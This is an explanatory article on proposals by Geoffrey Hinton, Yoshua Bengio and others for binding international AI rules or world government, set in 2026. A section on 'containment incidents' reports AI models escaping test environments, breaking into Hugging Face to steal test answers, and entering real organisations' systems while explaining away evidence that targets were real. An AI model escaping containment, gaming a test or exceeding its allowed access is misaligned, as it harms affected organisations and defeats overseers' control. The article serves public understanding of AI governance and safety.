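# Calls by leading AI researchers for a world government or binding international AI treaties

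## What is the difference between an AI treaty and a world government?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, made present-day artificial intelligence possible. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Both now warn that people could lose control of AI and want governments to act together. Hinton has said that humanity needs a world government that works, while Bengio has called for binding international agreements on the most advanced AI.

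Governments already listen to Bengio and Hinton on the science. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI's abilities and risks that world leaders asked for at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with comments from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and Hinton was a senior adviser. But the report makes no policy recommendations, so the calls for treaties and a world government are the two men's own. Those calls concern law and diplomacy, and neither man is a specialist in either field.

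An AI treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law to limit or supervise AI development. Each state decides for itself whether to accept it. A world government is a single authority above all states that can make laws and enforce them against those states. France or China would then have roughly the position that Texas or Bavaria has now, with powers of its own but under a higher law.

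### From declaration to world government

Between a joint statement and a world state lie several arrangements that governments have actually tried.

| Arrangement | Example | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Can a state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding declaration | Bletchley Declaration on AI (2023) | The governments that sign | Nobody | There is nothing to leave |
| Treaty without inspections | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Member states, by negotiation | Each state at home; others can complain to the UN Security Council | Yes, on three months' notice |
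| Treaty with an inspecting agency | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Member states, by negotiation | An agency inspects; the Security Council decides on penalties | Yes, on three months' notice |
| Body whose decisions bind its members | UN Security Council | Fifteen states, five of them with a veto | Member states, through sanctions or force that the Council approves | The UN Charter has no exit clause |
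| Body whose decisions bind its members | European Union | Ministers of the member states and an elected parliament | National authorities and courts; the EU's top court can fine a state | Yes; Britain left in 2020 |
| World government | None so far | A world legislature or executive | Its own courts and police | Probably not |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Inspectors make that kind of cheating harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the United Nations, uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It cannot punish a state that does, and its board can only report the case to the Security Council,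 where the matter becomes political.

Unlike the parties to an ordinary treaty, UN members have all agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those they dislike and had no vote on. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision. The Council therefore could not impose an AI rule on either of the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, against its will.

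The European Union has much more control over its members' affairs. A government that loses a vote there usually still has to comply, and many EU laws apply directly to companies and citizens. This matters for AI because companies, not governments, train most of the leading models. An AI treaty would bind countries such as the United States and China, which would then each have to pass a law binding their own companies. The EU can bind companies directly, as could a world government. But the EU has no army and relies on national police and courts, and its treaties explicitly allow any member to leave.

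The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the idea of "all humankind united under one common political authority". Kings, popes and philosophers have proposed one since ancient times, but arguably none has existed, though the entry's 2021 revision mentions writers who think one already exists, or is forming, in the global capitalist economy. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some scholars have a formal world state in mind and others a much looser system. The looser system might amount to a Security Council without vetoes. The formal state would resemble a federal country, and most federal countries do not let a member leave unilaterally. A call for "world government" is therefore vague unless it specifies which powers that government should have.

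### How a treaty comes to bind

When a president or minister signs a treaty, the country has usually shown that it intends to join but has not yet accepted the terms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not have to carry out the terms.

The next step is ratification, the domestic approval by which a state accepts a treaty it has signed. The United States has an unusually high threshold, two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block any treaty even when all 100 vote. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the required two-thirds. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, which also binds the country in international law, but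 a later president can drop such an agreement fairly easily.

Even a ratified treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. The treaty's text sets the condition for this, commonly a number of ratifications. The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and took almost three years to get them. The 1996 treaty against nuclear test explosions requires ratification by 44 listed states, several of which have not ratified it, so it is still not in force. The drafters of an AI treaty will also have to decide whose ratification to require. If any twenty countries can bring it into force, it may start quickly and without the countries that build the most advanced AI. If it requires ratification by the United States and China, either one can keep it from entering into force for everybody.

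States can also usually withdraw from a treaty. The biological and nuclear weapons treaties in the table both let a member leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In the United States, leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, thirty years after the Senate had approved it.

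### What the rules would cover

Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This group changes with every major release, so a rule that named particular models would be out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before February 2026, AI went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. Newer models have gone well past that.

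Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. The main fear about it is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also define loss of control as having no clear way to regain it. They describe a passive version too, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they are no longer in charge, even though no AI system has escaped.

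Compute is the chips and calculation that go into training or running an AI model. Engineers count the calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total for a training run is a rough measure of the effort behind a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, presuming that a model needs stricter rules if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

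Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, but the weights are a file that people can copy like any other.

### The containment incidents of 2026

Several of the calls for international rules respond to incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026 in which AI models acted outside the test environments meant to confine them. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models, with their usual safety limits reduced, could attack computer systems. The models got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter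 from the Center for AI Safety, a group that works on AI risk, reported that nobody had told the models to do this and that they were loose for several days before the company realised. OpenAI halted training for two weeks and tightened its controls. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that another of the company's models got onto the internet on 20 September, and that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. The company said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had put the system through further mock attacks.

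Other companies searched their records and found cases of their own. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, eventually reported four in which a model had entered real organisations' systems during a test. Staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The company concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists all of these cases.

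People disagree about how much the incidents prove. *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, describes the July case as a loss of control. It was not one under the definition above, because people did stop the models, though later than they should have. Critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four cases, but adds that isolation will sometimes fail and that models should behave well when it does. The disagreement affects what kind of law would help. A national regulator can deal with a careless company. But if capable models are becoming hard for even careful companies to contain, the problem extends to every country that trains them and to neighbouring countries.

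### Why national law may not be enough

All four of these companies are American, so a strict American law could have covered every case just described. Members of Congress have proposed such laws, including the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The incidents alone do not show that anyone needs a treaty, because the case for one depends on what a national law cannot cover.

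A national law cannot reach copies of a model in other countries. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the Center for AI Safety points out that they then have very little control over what people do with them. Many of the best Chinese models are open, and American companies use them. Congress could forbid Americans to train or run a certain kind of model, but it could not recall copies held abroad or stop a foreign laboratory from training the next one.

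Harm from AI also crosses borders. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government said that the agent had seen no personal information, so the damage was slight. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how late he learned of the breach, and he made it public only in September, after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Australia can protest after such an event and perhaps go to court, but it has no say in how a company in San Francisco runs its tests.

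Governments also fear losing ground. After meeting President Xi Jinping of China in September, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This fear does not always prevent regulation, since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for either country. But people inside the companies feel it too. More than 1,300 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July acknowledging that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, but did not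 ask it to sign a treaty.

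## What exactly have Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio asked for?

### Hinton's remark about world government

Hinton's call for a world government is one sentence in *Godfather of AI*, an interview with the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, released on 16 June 2025. Hinton said that, with people about to produce things more intelligent than themselves, "what we really need is a kind of world government that works", with thoughtful and intelligent people in charge. He immediately added that this is not what we have. Bartlett took that to mean a free-for-all, and Hinton then talked about capitalism and the pressure on companies to make profits.

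Hinton and Bartlett had been discussing European law. Hinton had said that the EU's AI rules are welcome but do not deal with most of the threats, and that they exempt military uses. He complained that governments will regulate companies and people but not themselves. Bartlett then asked what happens if Europe has rules and the rest of the world does not. Hinton said this puts Europe at a competitive disadvantage, and Bartlett gave the example of OpenAI products that reach European customers late. Hinton replied with the remark about world government.

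He was concerned that a country with strict rules loses business to a country without them. If every country had the same rules, none would lose business by obeying them. An AI treaty that all the important countries joined would also achieve this, so what he told Bartlett supports common rules but not a world government in particular.

Hinton described no institutions. He did not say who would make the world's laws, how anyone would choose or remove the thoughtful people in charge, or what should happen to a country that disobeyed. He does not seem to have used the phrase on other occasions. His remark reads most naturally as a complaint about existing governments.

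Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024) reports that he had already made the same complaint at a technology conference in Toronto in June 2024. He said that only governments are powerful enough to make the big companies spend serious money on safety experiments. But he described American politics as more or less paralysed, and said that defence departments would not let governments rule out weapons that choose their own targets.

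Five weeks after the Bartlett interview, Hinton appeared on another podcast, One Decision, in the episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). The co-host Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested a global disarmament treaty. "I don't think we can do that," Hinton answered. He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, while AI will do wonderful things for medicine, education and most industries, so no country will give it up. He said AI is also much harder to monitor, because an inspector would need access to all of a country's servers, and countries would refuse to let an inspector see everything.

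A world government that controlled AI would need much the same access as inspectors. If Hinton thinks states would refuse inspectors, he can hardly expect them to grant that access to an authority with power over them. This makes his remark hard to treat as a plan, though it makes sense as a wish.

### Where Hinton expects rivals to cooperate

Hinton's more considered view is that countries cooperate where their interests agree and compete where they conflict. He explained it most fully in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), a December interview by the head of a Chinese media company. He said that no government wants AI to take over, and that neither the United States nor China wants it to be easy to create new viruses with AI. He expects cooperation on preventing both. He sees no chance of cooperation on cyberattacks, fake videos or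 autonomous weapons, because one country's gain is another's loss. He also said that countries won't help one another make AI smarter, since each wants to have the smartest.

Hinton cites the Cold War as a precedent. He told the One Decision podcast that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear war even though they were enemies. He believes all countries could likewise cooperate to prevent an AI takeover.

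He is much gloomier about weapons. He recalled that about ten years earlier he and others had written to Britain's defence ministry asking it to regulate autonomous weapons. By his account, the ministry replied that such weapons were too far off to worry about, and also that they might be rather useful. His one hope is that countries will agree to limits after they have seen the weapons in use, as they did with poison gas after the First World War. He offered Ukraine as evidence that the gas rules work, which was a poor choice, because the US government had accused Russia in May 2024 of using a choking agent there. But his general point, that rules on weapons will come after the harm, does not depend on that example.

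Hinton has come closest to designing an institution in a scheme he described to Zhao. Each country would have a research institute with access to that country's most capable AI. The institute would test techniques for making the AI not want to take over, and check whether they still worked on a very capable system. The institutes would then share the techniques that worked, without revealing how their own country's AI was built. Hinton did not expect the United States to take part while Donald Trump was president. He suggested that European countries, Singapore and South Korea could begin, with China as perhaps a very important partner, and that the Americans might join later.

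This would require very little of governments. They would not face inspections or have to slow down AI development, and they could stop sending their results if they disliked the arrangement. The scheme depends on Hinton's openly stated assumption that making an AI benevolent is more or less a separate problem from making it smarter. If so, a country can share its safety methods without losing its lead.

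Bengio thinks this is only partly true. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper for the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, Bengio (2024) separated safety research that is safe to share from research that would also help others build stronger AI. For instance, an AI that predicts harm better can guard against it better, but it has to be more capable to predict well. There is some precedent for this overlap, since safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots far more useful as products. Governments might therefore hold back some of the most valuable results, even in the area where Hinton is most hopeful.

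Hinton puts his hope in research because he doubts that people could restrain a superintelligence that wanted to be free. He told Zhao that an off switch would not help, since a much smarter AI could talk the person in charge of it out of using it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution made mothers care. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people in that way, but he admits that nobody yet knows how. If he is right, even a perfect treaty would mainly give researchers more time to work this out.

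### Hinton's position in late 2026

In 2025 Hinton said repeatedly that nobody would stop the development of AI, but in September 2026 he supported slowing it down. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports his comments to Australia's ABC Radio on an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside his own company, then an agreement among leading companies in democratic countries on how fast to advance, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. He said that nobody knows whether people can keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them before finding out.

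Hinton has not strictly contradicted himself, because it can be foolish to do something that people are going to do anyway. But his advice is now quite radical, since taken literally it means that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has solved the control problem, however long that takes. His forecast has changed much less. In 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu's account of a podcast interview from 6 October, he insists that AI will not really stop, because it is too valuable in science, medicine and education and there is too much money behind it.

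In the same interview he backed the most specific rule he has asked for. Developers would have to show that a frontier AI product was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. Independent assessors, rather than the companies themselves, would judge the evidence. He apparently heard the idea at a briefing for US senators. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, records that he addressed one at the Capitol on 16 September. The meeting made him slightly more optimistic about politics, though he pointed out that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI. He thought there might be a year or two left to prepare rules and safety tests.

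Congress could create such an agency without asking any other country, so this is a proposal for national law. Requiring approval only for release would not prevent models from getting out during their developers' own tests, as they did in the containment incidents of 2026, because that can happen before a developer applies to release the model.

Hinton's press interviews that autumn were mostly about how little time is left. "We only have a couple of years to adapt", he told the Guardian in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He also defended his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, which he had described to Bartlett as a gut feeling. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The day the interview appeared, he, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed an open letter to ask for an international body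 on containing AI models that can hack.

In a second Guardian interview, on 3 November, Hinton said that people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, also reported his warning that AI could cause a major accident before the end of 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out banking or electricity. Hinton spoke to Channel 4 News, the British television programme, on 20 November. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, wrote that Hinton was pleased to see Anthropic warning about its own technology. He does not appear to have raised world government again in any of these interviews. The closest thing to a new international authority that he has endorsed is the containment body in the October letter, which would have a narrow job.

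### Bengio's treaty of 2023

Bengio has been asking for a treaty since 2023, and in far more detail. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July that the world needs an international treaty and a supporting UN agency "akin to the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would standardise across countries who may access powerful AI, how to defend against cyberattacks, what safety restrictions apply, and what counts as fair treatment of the people AI affects.

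States would agree on minimum standards, but each would write them into its own law and have its own regulators enforce them. Independent auditors would check AI systems for dangerous abilities, and it would be a crime to develop or use a system that had them. Countries would put pressure on one another through what he called commercial barriers, presumably restrictions on trade with those that ignored the standards. He wanted governments to scrutinize AI more closely than they do medicines, transport or nuclear power.

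He added a long list of further measures for governments to consider. People and companies with access to highly capable systems would need licences. Developers would register any model whose training used more than a set amount of compute, and only licence holders could get the weights of the most advanced models. Some items would be very hard to put into a treaty. One would tie every email and social media account to a person who had registered in person with identity documents, to stop AI systems from opening thousands of accounts. That would more or less end anonymous email, and few democracies seem likely to agree to it.

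Bengio also suggested strict requirements or outright bans on very advanced AI of types that may develop their own goals, until there is clear evidence that they are safe. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The proposal has become more drastic with time because this method is now a standard part of training the leading models. A government that adopted it today would have to halt most frontier development or supervise it very closely.

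Nine days after the hearing, Bengio (2023) advised the US National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that reports to the president, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* that the immediate priority should be talks with China. He proposed that the two countries agree on principles for managing and monitoring the risks, and on a procedure for revising them as the science improved. They would also promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other militarily or to destabilise each other's government or economy. Other countries would join later, through the UN or similar bodies.

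The later members would include countries without advanced AI. Bengio wanted to include them because the internet and viruses, both computer and biological, cross borders so easily. They would have to pass the agreed laws and accept international monitoring. In return, they would get a share of the benefits of AI, such as help in meeting the UN's development goals. Without these benefits, a poor country would have little reason to sign up for inspections.

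Starting with the United States and China seems right, because an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them. The promise about attacks is the weak part, because Hinton expects governments to refuse limits on military use, and it is hard to see how either country could tell whether the other had used AI to plan a cyberattack. The two would probably find it easier to agree on preventing loss of control first and leave the military promise for later.

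### A network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 article for the Journal of Democracy, Bengio argued that humanity needs a "Plan B" as well as a treaty, in case regulation fails. He wrote that some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners under pressure from rivals, and criminals will ignore the law. Somebody may therefore build a rogue AI, a powerful one that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it. If it is smarter than people, he argued, they will need help from AI that is also smarter than people.

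He proposed that a group of democracies set up laboratories in several countries to develop this defensive AI. The laboratories would be non-profit and independent of any government, although governments would provide most of the money. They would share their work with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else, so that neither criminals nor a rogue AI could study the defences. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. If they discovered something useful and safe, such as a medical advance, they would pass it on to universities and companies.

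An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their money and computers. A separate body representing the whole world, including dictatorships, would write safety standards for everyone. Bengio wanted a link with an institution such as the UN, so that a few rich countries would not hold all the power. In his statement to the advisory committee, he had suggested the network might begin with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

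The member states would take on heavier duties than under an ordinary treaty. They would have to pay for some of the most advanced AI in the world and let people they could not direct control it. They would also share secret research with foreign governments and install the resulting defences on their own networks. Governments already share intelligence and fund independent science, but they seldom give up control of something that might decide a war.

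The plan also fits awkwardly with his advice to talk to China first. While American diplomats negotiated in Beijing, the United States and its allies would be building secret AI meant to surpass anything published. A Chinese official could reasonably take this for a weapons programme. The rule against seeking dominance would not reassure him much, because the secrecy would prevent him from checking that the laboratories obeyed it. Bengio's answer is to share some of the safety methods with every country, including those outside the network. That would help, but the most powerful systems would still belong to one side.

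### Bengio's conditions for a treaty

By 2024 Bengio was writing more about whether a treaty could work. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published around the middle of that year, gives two conditions for success. Governments must share an interest in the treaty, and each must be able to check that the others are complying. Avoiding human extinction is a common interest, he argued, but governments will act on it only if they really understand the risk. Checking compliance is the bigger problem, because AI is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide.

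Bengio's suggested solution is verification through hardware. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which very few companies can make. States could agree that these chips will run only code approved by an authority they choose jointly. Bengio acknowledged that this could fail if somebody found a way to train powerful AI with far less compute, or if thieves copied the weights of a finished model and ran it on ordinary machines.

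Bengio was blunter in the Aspen paper that October. He wrote that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty, so nobody could tell whether states were keeping one, and they might not even sign it. He wanted governments to start developing verification technology at once, because it would take years. This meant that the treaty he had asked for in 2023 could not yet work.

The same paper asked for a change in who builds the most advanced AI. It argued that governments should have much more visibility into the work and control over it, perhaps through partnerships in which companies do frontier research under government security and also sell safe products. He warned against treating this as a contest with other countries. He argued that rushing to build powerful AI before an adversary does makes it more likely that developers will lose control of it, or that the winner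 will become too powerful to resist.

He pointed to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model for the organisation itself. He noted that an international convention created CERN and that it has to obey the regulations of its host countries, which in turn have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several sets of people can therefore stop it from doing something dangerous. But he wrongly called both CERN and the agency non-governmental. Each belongs to its member states, whose representatives govern it. Since he wants AI laboratories at arm's length from governments, CERN is a less helpful model than he suggests.

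### Bengio at the Security Council

*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, December 2025) groups the dangers into destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. It argues that societies will flourish alongside very advanced AI only if they manage it as a global public good, a phrase Bengio had already used in a talk. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Bengio's view is that market forces and rivalry between states should not decide how AI develops.

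Economists usually reserve "public good" for something that everyone can enjoy and nobody can be excluded from, such as a world without smallpox. Frontier AI doesn't fit that definition at present, because companies own it and charge for it. Safety from a rogue AI would fit better, since a country would enjoy it even if it paid nothing towards it.

On 23 September 2026, after a summer of containment incidents, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. The text is on his website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He asked the members to agree that nobody, whether a business or a state, may build AI capable of doing harm on a large scale. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and, later, safe to deploy. They would need a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and liability insurance, and would have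 to report every security incident. He also wanted countries to agree on what counts as an incident and to report them through a shared system.

He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. The race results from choices, he said, many of them the companies' own. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." But he added that nobody should count on them to slow down, which is why he wants governments to step in.

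Bengio's demand for proof before training goes further than his Senate testimony, in which he asked developers only to document a safety analysis at that stage. It would also cover dangerous behaviour during internal tests, which Hinton's drug-style approval would not. But it is hard to see how a developer could meet it. A model gains its abilities during training, and developers often discover them only afterwards. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no highly reliable way to design AI guaranteed to be safe. If regulators had applied his rule strictly then, they would have had to refuse a licence for any model powerful enough to be dangerous. He may well accept that. He told the Council he is confident that people can build AI that stays under their control, and that he is working on it himself.

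Insurance would probably help less than it seems. An insurer can make a company more careful by charging more for risky work, and it can cover the losses when a hospital is hacked or a bank has to close for a week, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accident, so US law has capped the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957.

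Bengio told the Council much more about what developers should do than about what states should do. He asked for safe AI "guaranteed by international agreements", but did not use the word treaty or mention the UN agency that he had proposed in 2023. To carry out his requests, a government would at least have to set up a licensing office, pay for independent experts and share incident reports with rivals. He did not say what would happen to a government that refused. He may have been tactful because his audience included the five states with vetoes.

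### How the two compare

Both men want governments to restrain AI companies, and both fear losing control of AI more than most politicians do. Hinton has often described the problem but only occasionally suggested remedies. He has wished for better government, loosely outlined a plan for sharing safety research, and supported testing AI before release. Bengio has made more specific proposals, which cover the order of negotiations, the type of agency needed, the duties of developers and a way to check compliance. But they still leave large gaps, since they do not settle how much compute should trigger the rules, how the agency's members would vote, or what penalty a powerful state would face for cheating.

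They also disagree about what states can be persuaded to accept. Hinton thinks governments will never let outsiders look at their servers. Bengio hopes that special chips could confirm that a country is following the rules without anyone searching its data. If the chips work, much of Hinton's objection to a global treaty would no longer apply; otherwise, his modest exchange of research may be about as much as rivals will agree to.

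Hinton asked for a world government of intelligent and thoughtful people, a remark that focuses on the quality of the rulers. Bengio cares more about whether anyone can stop them. In the Journal of Democracy article, he compared a dictator to a learning program that settles on one explanation of its data and is then far too sure of it, and a democracy to a program that weighs every plausible explanation against the others. On this view, even clever and well-meaning rulers are dangerous if nobody can overrule them. Hinton sees some of this danger too. He told Zhao that AI makes it very easy for a government to suppress dissent, in both the United States and China.

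A single world authority is therefore close to what Bengio is trying to avoid. He wants several laboratories because one laboratory, or one strong authority over all of them, would be a single point of failure. In 2024 he warned that AI could help autocrats extend their dominance and "bring about an autocratic world government". He would presumably prefer a democratic one, but he also worries about democracies collapsing.

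Bengio's own proposals still need some central power. Whoever approves the code that advanced chips may run would have a veto over advanced AI. Licensing also concentrates power, and Bengio admitted that it could leave a few laboratories with far too much. His remedies are to put outsiders on the boards of AI companies, to make many licence holders work for the public benefit, and to spread the most advanced research over several countries. All three would make abuse harder, but spreading the research would also create more places where someone could steal model weights and more teams that might lose control of a model.

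Bengio accepts that risk because he thinks the laboratories could protect the world from one another's mistakes. A rogue AI from one laboratory would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. Hinton has a similar idea, that only other caring AIs could restrain one that had gone wrong. But less than a year after the article, Bengio raised an objection that also applies to his laboratories. He was arguing against giving powerful AI to everyone, and wrote that good AIs might not defeat even a small number of rogue ones. A rogue AI could choose a form of attack that favours the attacker, such as releasing an engineered disease, and many people might die before the defenders found a cure.

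## Which other researchers want binding international rules, and who disagrees?

Since 2023, researchers have addressed many open letters and joint statements about AI to governments. Hinton, Bengio or both signed nearly all of those below.

| Date | Statement | Who signed | What they asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Open letter for an AI treaty | Bengio, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others | Ratify a treaty that caps training compute |
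| September 2024 | Venice statement | Western and Chinese scientists | Set up national safety authorities, and later an international body |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 people and 70 organisations | Agree by the end of 2026 on what to forbid |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Scientists, politicians and celebrities | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
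| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Help build the tools for slowing down |
| September 2026 | Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion | More than 20 researchers | Prepare for AI that automates AI research |
| October 2026 | Letter on containment | More than 400 scientists | Create a body that sets containment standards and records failures |

### Treaties, red lines and a ban

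The October 2023 letter contains the most explicit call for an AI treaty. Its signatories wanted a worldwide cap on the compute used to train any one model, lowered over time because programmers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. A commission would check compliance, and a joint laboratory would do safety research. Countries would also get access to AI models known to be safe, which would give them less reason to race. The letter came out shortly before the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed only to a non-binding declaration.

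Most scientists who spoke up in 2024 put national regulation first. In May, Hinton, Bengio and more than twenty others published a paper in the journal Science on managing extreme risks from AI. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. The Venice statement that September also put national measures first. Fortune (2024) reported that the signatories wanted each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents at home and works with its counterparts abroad. An international body to prevent the development of dangerous models would come only in the long term.

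The Venice meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Western and Chinese scientists together. In Beijing in March 2024, they had agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that countries could verify. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in both Beijing and Venice. These statements are the best evidence that Chinese experts share the fear of losing control of AI, though neither Fu nor the Chinese professors could commit their government.

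The Global Call for AI Red Lines took up the same idea at the UN in September 2025. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, explains that some of the proposed limits concern what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, while others concern what AI systems can do themselves, such as develop chemical weapons or replicate without human help. Former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia and several other countries backed the call, as did staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu. CoinGeek counted ten Nobel laureates among the backers and listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a supporting organisation.

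Jackson describes this as a demand for binding rules, but the organisers suggested a binding treaty only as the last stage. Countries would first draft the red lines and scientists would publish standards for checking them. International forums would then endorse the red lines by the end of 2026, so a non-binding declaration would have met the deadline. With less than four weeks left, governments have not produced one. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for a global pact on the single principle that humans must always control AI.

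The October 2025 statement, issued a month after the red lines, was much blunter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only with "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The idea has some appeal across parties. CyberScoop reported that the signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama.

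The statement is a couple of sentences long and leaves out who would impose the prohibition and how anyone would recognise a forbidden project. An effective ban would need something like a treaty, since each country's laws apply only within its borders. It might also last for decades, because AI researchers disagree so much about safety that a broad consensus could take that long. Some of the signatories would probably be content with that.

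### Requests from inside the industry

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, came from employees of the companies building AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter and passed on an early count comparing signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. This small minority included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

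The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down, but took no position on whether governments should use that option. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that those he had talked to "don't want a pause". Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further, writing that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball thought that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

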